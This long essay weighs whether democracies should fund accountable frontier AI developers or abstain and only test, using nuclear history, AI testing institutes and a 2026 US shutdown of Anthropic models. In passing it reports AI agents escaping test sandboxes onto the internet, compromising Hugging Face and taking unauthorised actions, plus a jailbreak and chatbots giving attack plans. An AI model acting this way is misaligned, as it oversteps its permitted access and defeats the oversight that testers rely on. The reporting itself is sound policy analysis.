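# Must a Society Take Part in a Dangerous Technology to Govern It? The Case for Publicly Funded and Accountable AI Developers

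## The argument, the counterargument and the terms

Some technologies are dangerous enough that a society may want to give them up, but useful enough that others may build them anyway. Debate over such technologies is often about whether a country can govern something it does not make. Advocates of taking part hold that a society that stops building, funding or studying a dangerous technology loses the expertise and influence it needs to govern it. For artificial intelligence (AI), they conclude that democracies should fund the developers most committed to safety and hold them to account. Opponents answer that studying and testing AI can teach a society enough to govern it, and that building AI permanently removes choices from later governments.

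### Frontier AI developers and the danger of their systems

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, so which organisations qualify changes as models improve. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and California based its own on the amount of computation. Its 2025 law on frontier AI covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the law firm Orrick in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

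Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American companies, lead AI development in December 2026. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine benchmarks of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 62 points and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60. The best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, come from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. Artificial Analysis (2026) put them 12 points behind the leader in October, up from 3.

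People can use these systems to do harm. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a test by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress. Its investigators posed as would-be attackers, and four leading chatbots gave them usable plans for setting off a bomb and for sabotaging the electricity grid, in less than 12 hours each time. The systems can also do harm that nobody asked for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, during a test of their hacking skills, had got onto the internet and compromised part of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Business Standard describes that incident and adds that OpenAI later rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools and access the model could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing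 each step.

The speed of AI progress makes both dangers harder to manage. AI now does part of the work of building the next generation of AI, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Kornbluh cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly for this reason.

### Engagement, disengagement and abstention

Engagement means building, funding or closely studying a technology oneself. Disengagement means ending or refusing all three. Abstention, which lies between them, means refusing to build the technology but continuing to study and test it.

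A dispute among AI safety writers in November 2026 illustrates the difference between disengaging and abstaining. The blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As quoted in Zvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he describes it as the view that careful companies must stop regardless of what their rivals do, and that worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) instead proposes that a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI announce that it has stopped research on new capabilities, move those staff to alignment and existing products, and resume training if nobody else pauses. This company would have abstained rather than disengaged, because a year later it would still have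 its models, its experts and the ability to reverse its decision, unlike a company whose people had all quit.

These terms overlap because close study counts as engagement. A society that abstains gives up only building the technology and is still engaged with it.

### The argument for taking part

1. Governing a technology takes expertise in it.
2. Expertise comes from engagement.
3. Someone will build the technology, whatever any one society does.
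4. Careful builders should therefore be among those at the frontier.
5. Private money pulls careful builders off course.
6. Democracies should therefore fund careful builders and hold them to account.

Anthropic and defenders of its strategy have made most of the published case for premises 2 to 4. Critics of the AI companies have made most of the case for premises 5 and 6. Someone can easily accept one set of premises and reject the other.

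Premise 1 concerns governance capacity, meaning the knowledge, access, influence and legal authority needed to set and enforce rules for a technology. California's threshold illustrates how much knowledge even a simple-looking rule requires. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 3 × 10²⁵ a year later at the slow rate and under 2 × 10²⁴ at the fast one, so it would fall below the legal threshold with its abilities unchanged. Somebody on the public side has to notice this and know where to move the threshold. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reports METR's finding that the companies' safety policies vary substantially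 and have no common threshold for a dangerous capability, so there is no shared industry standard to copy.

Premise 2 rests on the idea of tacit knowledge, know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is an early statement of this argument for AI. The company wrote that progress in science and engineering is hard "without close contact with our object of study", which for safety research means the largest models. It argued that the worst problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how the methods change as models grow. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models too. Anthropic admitted in the same document that safety research requiring frontier models can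 speed up the arrival of dangerous ones.

All four of those reasons support having access to large models. Anthropic concluded that the work needs an institution that is able to handle such models and willing to put safety first. That could be a company that trains them or, perhaps, a laboratory that only examines them. If studying the models closely is enough to gain the expertise, premise 2 can be true without supporting the case for building them.

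Premise 3 is a forecast, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, treats it as a reason for his company's existence. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or simply hands it to authoritarian powers, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company's Anthropic Institute, makes the more conditional claim that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up. Zvi disputes what follows from the forecast, fully rejecting the inference that it is fine to do a harmful thing because someone else would otherwise do it.

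Premise 4 has two versions, which rely on different mechanisms. Amodei's version relies on imitation. A careful company at the frontier publishes its safety techniques, attracts good people and customers, and so pushes its rivals to match it, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". For example, he asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that the effect is strongest for the company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

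In Alexander's version, a lead matters because it gives careful companies time. According to Vitalik Buterin's summary in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), these companies first build the largest lead they can. They pause together when AI is about to become truly dangerous, use the lead to make one system safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Amodei explicitly says that his Race to the Top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. Alexander, too, sees his plan as a fallback; Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes him as preferring a mutual pause that includes governments. Even Zvi, who thinks people should mostly stop building these systems, gives some support to the value of a lead. He writes in *AI #197* that some of AI's unforeseen new abilities may have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American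 models did not hold a large lead.

Both versions require a way to tell a careful company from one that only sounds careful. A safety-committed developer is one that claims to put safety above speed and profit and has bound itself to do so in a way that can be checked.

Premise 5 rests on the same economics as pollution, where the producer keeps the profit and others bear the harm. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study that polled 272 experts, applies this to AI. A developer stands to gain trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but if that AI leads to human extinction, nobody will be left to hold the developer liable. Every developer, even a careful one, therefore has reason to rush and to spend too little on safety, because a company that slows down alone can lose customers, capital and researchers to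 its rivals. That is why the heads of several leading developers mostly asked for joint action when they called in September 2026 for pacing (slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up).

Stock-market listings add to the pull. The Los Angeles Times, in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking share offerings, although OpenAI said it would hold off for the year while it continued its safety work. Kornbluh notes that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion even though it had warned investors in its filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify". Amodei himself writes that commercial incentives spur a race to the bottom, but he thinks the Race to the Top can counteract it. He and the proponents of premise 5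 therefore agree that the pull exists but disagree about how strong it is.

Premise 6 combines a claim about money with a claim about legitimacy. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions without political accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* similarly concludes that the companies have no democratic authorisation for what they do and no forum before which they must justify their safety decisions. Public money could create such a forum. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that legislatures that fund AI programmes can attach questions about control to the grant. The step from premise 5 to premise 6 also assumes that public money influences a developer less than private money does, or in a better direction. Public opinion does not clearly favour funding. Austin cites a poll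 in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation and 63% wanted a pause in AI development and data-centre construction until safeguards are in place.

In premise 6, accountability means that someone outside the developer can inspect it, block its plans, or both. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner with the same kind of standing access to a developer's systems as an employee. Stop authority is the legal or contractual power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. A golden share gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over named company decisions. A state can go further and do the work itself, in a national laboratory (a research site that the state owns and funds, often run by a contractor) or in a publicly owned developer, which some reformers now propose. Any of these arrangements can suffer regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve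 the industry it oversees. A government that has put money into a developer has one more reason to regulate it leniently.

### The argument for abstaining

- **A.** Abstaining keeps choices open.
- **B.** Building narrows them.
- **C.** A society can gain expertise without building.
- **D.** Democracies should therefore abstain, and spend their money on study, testing and the means to enforce restraint.

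Premise A is a claim about option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. When a step is irreversible and knowledge is still improving, waiting has value even for someone who leans towards going ahead. The advocates of building accept this too. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates, Anthropic among them, had so far concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and controls on chip exports. Advocates and opponents of building disagree about which course keeps more options open.

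Barnett wants major governments to remain able to impose sufficient restrictions if they come to believe that further development poses unacceptable risks. In the regime he describes, states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, restrict research that undermines the ban and inspect one another.

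Premise B depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run the finished model. Inspectors can hope to find the large installations, but once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, they would have to watch the small ones as well. Deleting the model would not solve this, because a state could hardly prove to its rivals that it had destroyed every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Barnett sorts the ways of losing control by how far governments could reverse them. He rates the development or release of a dangerous model, and continued progress in algorithms, as almost impossible to reverse, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the political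 influence of AI companies as reversible.

None of this depends on who trains the model or why, so a safety-committed developer that trains a dangerous system uses up the same option as a reckless one. Vitalik makes a related objection to premise 4. He says Alexander's plan differs entirely in tone from open calls for American dominance, but that the conduct is "basically the exact same thing" because each side believes it is the good one and accelerates to stay ahead of the bad ones.

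The most readily available evidence on premise C is the work of outside testers. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that external evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute and METR, examined Fable 5.2 and its sister model Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November 2026. Neither organisation trains its own frontier models. Advocates of building can reply that the testers could examine these models only because a company had built them, and that they saw what the company let them see.

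Conclusion D is stronger for a group of states than for one. Barnett accepts that a state slowing its development alone risks falling behind its rivals, and he concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification. He therefore addresses premise 3 directly. Amodei plans around the likelihood that someone will build the technology, whereas Barnett proposes to reduce that likelihood while a few factories still produce nearly all the advanced chips.

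### The decisions that depend on each premise

A legislator, official or citizen would meet the choices in roughly this order.

| Decision | Premises at stake | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| What a government must know and control | 1, 2, C | Which kinds of expertise come only from building |
| Whether to give the technology up altogether | 2, 3 | What earlier societies lost by doing so, and whether others went on building |
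| Whether to refuse to build and still keep the choice | 3, A, B, C, D | Whether restraint can last while rivals continue |
| Which developers to trust | 4 | Whether outsiders can check a developer's promises |
| Whether to fund developers that stay private | 5, 6 | Whether public money changes the incentives that private money creates |
| Whether the state should own a developer | 5, 6 | Whether ownership ends the commercial pull or puts a political one in its place |
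| What inspectors may see and stop | 6 | Who can refuse, and whether the refusal holds |
| How to limit the state's own power over AI | 6 | Whether courts, legislatures and voters can check a government that pays for AI |

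## What a government needs to know and control, and which parts come only from building

### The 1946 argument that a regulator must also build

The idea that nobody can govern a technology from outside is older than AI. In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, to work out how the world might control atomic energy. It appointed five consultants: David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power company), the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, the telephone executive Chester Barnard and two other businessmen. They toured the uranium plants at Oak Ridge and the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. That March they set out their conclusions in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

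The consultants first tried to design a system in which countries would promise not to make atomic bombs and an international agency would check by inspection that they kept the promise. They concluded unanimously that inspection could not work on its own. Much the same plants make fuel for power stations and material for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what the owners of a legal plant meant to do with its output. Inspectors would also fall behind as methods changed. The plants at Oak Ridge were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but nothing in physics required that, and inspectors who had never heard of a new, smaller process would not know what to look for. The consultants therefore wanted a controlling agency "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone trying to evade it.

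The consultants also doubted that good scientists would agree to work as inspectors. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 of them, who would have to check people as well as meters and would spend most of their time auditing and looking for bad faith. The consultants thought this work offered "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task".

They proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would do the dangerous work itself. It would own the uranium mines, run the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still do licensed work that could not easily lead to a weapon, such as making radioactive tracers for medicine or running power stations on fuel treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. Barnard and colleagues expected the Authority's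 staff to recognise new dangers because they would be working at the forefront of the field, and expected the work to attract people as good as those who had run the wartime programme. Policing would also be simpler. Any uranium mine outside the Authority would be illegal whatever its owner intended, so opening one would itself be a warning.

Advocates of taking part in AI can find most of their argument here, but the consultants wanted a single developer that belonged to everyone and had no competitors, because they saw rivalry between countries as the central problem. A government that funds one careful AI company among several gains the expertise the consultants wanted but leaves the rivalry in place. Their plan also depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, which meant that an agency controlling uranium would control everything made from it.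 AI has no ingredient like that. Advanced chips come closest, but better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips that a given capability requires.

The United Nations never adopted the plan. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it there for the United States, adopted most of it as his own, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. The consultants had deliberately avoided discussing punishment, but Baruch insisted on "immediate and certain" penalties that no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days after his speech in June 1946, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty banning atomic weapons instead. The Soviet Union had no bomb and, as Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes, insisted on keeping its veto. Acheson's committee had also left the United States free to go on making bombs until some unspecified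 later stage. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* explains that the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. An arms race followed, and nobody found out whether an agency that ran the mines and reactors would have regulated them better than one that only inspected them.

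### Know-how that people carry

How quickly a regulator falls behind depends on how much of the knowledge about a technology is written down, where the regulator can read it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that much of what bomb designers know is tacit, so others learn it by working beside them or by long trial and error.

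*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* retells for newspaper readers the main cases from research by Mackenzie and Spinardi of Edinburgh, who drew on history and interviews with American weapons designers. It describes how Manhattan Project physicists expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, even advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because its task would be too simple. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb the Americans were about to test. Soviet designers set out to copy it with Stalin's full backing and needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original. Part of the delay came from producing plutonium in a country the war had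 wrecked. Britain also began by copying the design, which several of its own scientists had worked on, but it took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a noticeably different bomb.

This supports the case for taking part, because a government that keeps only the files may find that it cannot use them. By 1995, American computer programs for designing nuclear weapons ran to as many as a million lines, but designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that human judgement was still necessary. The United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers left, and the number was falling as they retired.

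MacKenzie and Spinardi also drew a conclusion that supports the other side. They argued that if design work stops and no new generation learns it, then in an important though qualified sense nuclear weapons will have been uninvented, because rebuilding them would require something like the original process of invention. Ritchie's (2023) *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* accordingly counts the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that make disarmament hard to reverse. A society that lets its know-how lapse loses expertise, but it also makes the weapon harder to build, both for itself and for anyone who might have learned from it. If only one country does this, it alone loses the expertise, and its rivals can build the weapon as easily as before. MacKenzie and Spinardi also caution that people prepared to take short cuts might still put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

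AI fits this picture only in part. A file of model weights contains the model's abilities, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without knowing how to train one, whereas a sketch of a bomb did not contain its builders' skills. Training still takes know-how, but that know-how spreads fast. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on hacking tasks. They performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. By comparison, the Soviet Union took four years to copy the Trinity bomb. A single country that stopped training AI models would therefore do much less to make the technology scarce than the history of the bomb suggests. Copying also helps governments, because an outsider who obtains a model can examine exactly the same object as the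 people who made it.

### Understanding and testing

A government may have to build AI systems to gain some of the abilities it needs to govern AI, but not others. It needs to know both how the technology works and where it is heading, and what a particular system can do, which it learns by testing.

Britain has done the most to test frontier AI without building it. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the country has no major AI developer of its own; Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. Mint's *AI oversight* calls the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the world's best-funded agency for testing cutting-edge models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more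 funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government announced a further £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

AISI has made findings that matter to a regulator without needing a frontier model of its own. In April 2026 it reported that a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. In August its testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions in the laboratory, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. It has also run large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people, published in *Science*. This work did require research staff and the freedom to design experiments, so the consultants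 of 1946, who wanted regulators to do both research and development, were right about the research.

Its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has better access but much less money. It gets $10 million a year, according to Mint. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release and keep studying them afterwards, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration also renegotiated the agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024, so CAISI now has arrangements with five developers. It has also published an evaluation of China's DeepSeek.

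Money affects what a test can find. In July 2026 AISI warned that estimates of a model's hacking ability depend on how much computing power the testers use, and concluded that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). If that is right, an agency on $10 million a year risks passing an unsafe model because it could not afford more thorough tests. But the American government has other testers, including the National Security Agency, which has reportedly obtained Mythos and run its own tests on it (The Star, *US to assess new AI models before their release*).

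Outsiders can test a model more easily than they can understand the technology behind it. A tester usually sees a model when it is nearly finished, while the people who trained it know which methods they tried, what each improvement cost and what they expect the next model to do. Without that knowledge, a government would struggle to forecast capabilities or to recognise a training run hidden behind an unfamiliar method, just as inspectors would struggle to find a uranium plant of a kind they had never heard of.

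Building a system does not guarantee that its makers understand it, however. In September 2026 Anthropic published a review of four incidents in which its own models had reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be closed. And because tacit knowledge belongs to people, a government can hire those who have it, but only benefits if it can keep them. CAISI appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, as its director, and he was reportedly out after four days, according to Axios. A country can hire this expertise only as long as other organizations train models and their former staff want public jobs, so it is easier for one country to abstain from building than it would be for all of them.

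### Access on another country's terms

Every test described so far needed a developer or government to hand over the model, unless it was free to download. On 12 June 2026 the US government showed that it could quickly take a model away.

That day Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on sale only days earlier. The order, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m., applied inside the United States as well as abroad and included the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

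The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws found this way were minor, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government did not publish its evidence.

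The order immediately raised concern in Europe about dependence on American technology. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, writes that it confirmed some of Europe's worst fears about an American "kill switch". Many of the politicians whose reactions Euronews (2026) collected wanted more investment in European technology. They came from rival parties and included Gabriel Attal, presidential candidate of Emmanuel Macron's party, as well as Jordan Bardella and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders (AI Frontiers, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, 2026). The French AI and Digital Council, in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), urged European states to make mastering their digital dependence a priority. Brookings, an American research institute, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, called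 the cutoff "another wake-up call". Some 46 countries were already putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects, meant to give them control over their own AI.

The order lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic announced on 30 June that the government had lifted the controls, and Bove (2026) reports that Fable 5 was back worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also tightened its safeguards and offered the US government more early access to its models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Sobhan (2026) notes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

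Countries without a frontier developer lost the use of a product, Fable 5, for eighteen days. American customers lost it too, and so would anyone who still preferred it in a country that had funded its own model well below the frontier. Keeping a copy of an open-weight model is a cheaper way to ensure continuity of service than building a model. It requires no training know-how and nobody can withdraw it, though even the best open-weight models trail the closed leaders.

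The damage to testing lasted longer. AISI had worked with Anthropic on Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it on 1 September. TNW, citing the Financial Times, describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chairman that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched more models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these from the British until American officials had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the reason was that "they're American companies", and that the policy applied to every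 new frontier model. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also did not have Mythos 5.1, and it began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks.

British access then recovered. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The institute also examined Fable 5.2 before its release in November. Narayan acknowledged that the arrangement was not secure. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

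Analysts disagree about the lesson. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, calls any national AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a network of foreign testers can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, blames voluntary testing and wants governments to make it compulsory. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, called the September decision a "worrying precedent" and said AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right, keeping a model from AISI also deprives Americans of better testing.

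A government can test AI models without building them, but secure access to a closed model seems to require either law or a developer within the government's reach. Money alone has not been enough, since Britain spends more than six times as much on testing as the United States does and still had to wait for access.

### Legal authority

The June order shows that legal authority over AI depends little on expertise in building it. The Commerce Department trains no frontier models, but it could switch one off because the company that made it was American. Anthropic, which had the expertise, could only object. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control laws, which govern the transfer of sensitive technology and which Lutnick stretched to cover the use of a model.

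If Anthropic's account of the jailbreak is accurate, the department also used its authority without understanding enough to use it well. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, and asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The federal government has since kept reviewing new models under a framework it has not published.

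The European Union has tried to gain authority over AI developers based elsewhere. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself and request access to it, including its source code. Under Articles 93 and 101, the Commission can ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act covers any company that offers its models in the EU, wherever it trained them. Because developers want to sell in the EU, it can demand access that the UK has to request.

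The limit of that power would show if a developer faced a European demand for access and an American instruction to refuse it. The developer would have to weigh a fine, or the loss of European customers, against its relations with its own government. The White House's reported request in September suggests that this could happen. In such a conflict, a large market helps a government, and having the developer under its own jurisdiction helps more, but the state need not own or fund that developer. California's law on frontier models, for example, applies to companies the state has not funded.

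A government can also give up its own authority. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to share their safety test results with the government, and President Trump rescinded the order shortly after taking office. That was a political decision, which technical expertise would not have prevented. CAISI's agreements with the companies partly replace the order, but the centre has no statute like Europe's behind it.

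### Influence over rules that others write

Countries and movements can lose influence by not paying attention, and some writers on the American left say this has happened to their own side. They trace the problem to 2021, when Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described large language models as "stochastic parrots" that string words together without understanding them. On their account, much of the left took the phrase to mean that AI could never do much more, and came to dismiss warnings about dangerous capabilities as advertising for the companies. It went on to campaign, with some success, against data centres and against the use of chatbots as therapists and lawyers. The rules on capabilities were left to moderate technical experts and to politicians whose main concern was competition with China. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has demanded that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause development,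 is the chief exception.

The people who make this charge are trying to recruit the left to a cause, and they offer an interpretation of events rather than a measurement. Bender and Gebru's objections to the models' environmental impact and to the biases in their training data also hold whether or not the models understand anything. But the charge is plausible within those limits, because a movement that thinks a capability is imaginary has no reason to propose rules for it. Nobody in this argument lost influence because they lacked a laboratory, so the remedy would be to study the technology and take the results seriously.

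There is better evidence about African governments. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that ten African states and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, as well as the national AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union's own. It codes each document for tone, emphasis on development and attention to risk. All fourteen strategies scored high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, and six countries' scored low.

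Where the documents did cover risk, they concentrated on what Iluobe and Selvan call proximate safety, near-term harms such as disinformation, biased algorithms and breaches of privacy. They contained little on structural safety, the longer-term dangers of concentrated power, weakened democratic oversight and AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan argue that dependence on foreign technology is building up now, and that infrastructure and rules are hard to change once in place. They therefore reject, in part, the claim that poor countries must put off these concerns. Their method covers only governments' public statements, so it cannot show what officials know or do. The countries in the sample are also among the most active on AI in Africa, where most states have no national strategy.

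Only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes, and tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African settings, where languages, infrastructure and state capacity differ. Iluobe and Selvan list the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and a handful of Asian economies as the main participants in the forums that shape the rules. Britain's place on that list is evidence against the claim that only builders have a say. Britain has a well-funded institute whose findings other governments want, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, still considered it well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines after the September refusals. Few African governments could match the institute's budget, and even that has not guaranteed Britain access. Iluobe and Selvan recommend that African governments join the safety forums early, while the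 standards are still open to change, and do not ask them to train frontier models.

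## What happened when societies gave up a dangerous technology

AI is too new to show what happens to a country decades after it declines to build a technology, but older technologies have a longer record. Governments have stopped, refused or debated refusing nuclear weapons, biological weapons, research on human embryos, nuclear power and solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). In each case we can ask what a society gave up, what expertise it kept, who then wrote the rules, and what it missed.

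### Nuclear weapons: Ireland and Sweden

Ireland had no nuclear weapons or nuclear industry to give up, so its case tests whether an outsider can influence how a technology is governed. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, began the diplomacy that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, in which most countries eventually promised never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Aiken first raised the idea at the United Nations in 1958, and it nearly failed. The United States was planning to share nuclear weapons with its NATO allies, and its diplomats at first opposed him, according to declassified papers described in *How Ireland helped avoid nuclear war*. He withdrew his draft resolution and asked for a vote on a single paragraph, which acknowledged that more nuclear-armed states would endanger peace. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions, according to the Wilson Center's *The Aiken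 Factor*. He brought the idea back every year until the General Assembly unanimously called for a binding agreement in December 1961.

In a confidential report to Dublin, *Irish Resolution on Preventing the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the Irish diplomat Seán Ronan (1961) explained how Ireland got that result. The Irish showed their draft to both Cold War blocs before the session and moved a reference to inspection into the preamble to satisfy the Soviet Union. France still would not vote for the text, so the Irish arranged for the committee to adopt it by acclamation, which spared France from voting. Sweden put forward a bolder resolution that year, about countries refusing to host their allies' weapons. It passed in committee by 57 votes to 12, but the United States, Britain and France voted against it.

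Ireland was able to start the process that led to the treaty, although Aiken's critics in the Irish parliament had said that a tiny country with no nuclear industry should leave such matters to the great powers. The critics were partly right about who would finish it. After 1961 Ireland stayed out of the detailed negotiations, reasoning that the nuclear powers had the knowledge and the interests at stake. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the committee that negotiated the treaty. The final text let the five countries that had already tested a nuclear weapon keep their weapons in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Aiken's cabinet colleague Seán MacEntee had raised the problem of inequality in January 1961.

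Sweden had much more to give up. Its defence research institute, FOA, started work on nuclear weapons in 1945. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter, 2001), a history written for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate from declassified files, concludes that the country had a latent capacity to produce the weapons by 1955. By the end of the 1950s, FOA had about a hundred scientists and engineers working on the design, according to Arms Control Wonk's *The Blue and Yellow Bomb (part 2)* (2009). AB Atomenergi, a majority state-owned company, planned the civilian nuclear programme so that its reactors could also make plutonium for bombs if parliament ever asked for them (Jonter, *Nuclear weapons research in Sweden*). In 1965 the military estimated that 100 warheads would cost 1,950 million kronor and that production could start five and a half years after a decision.

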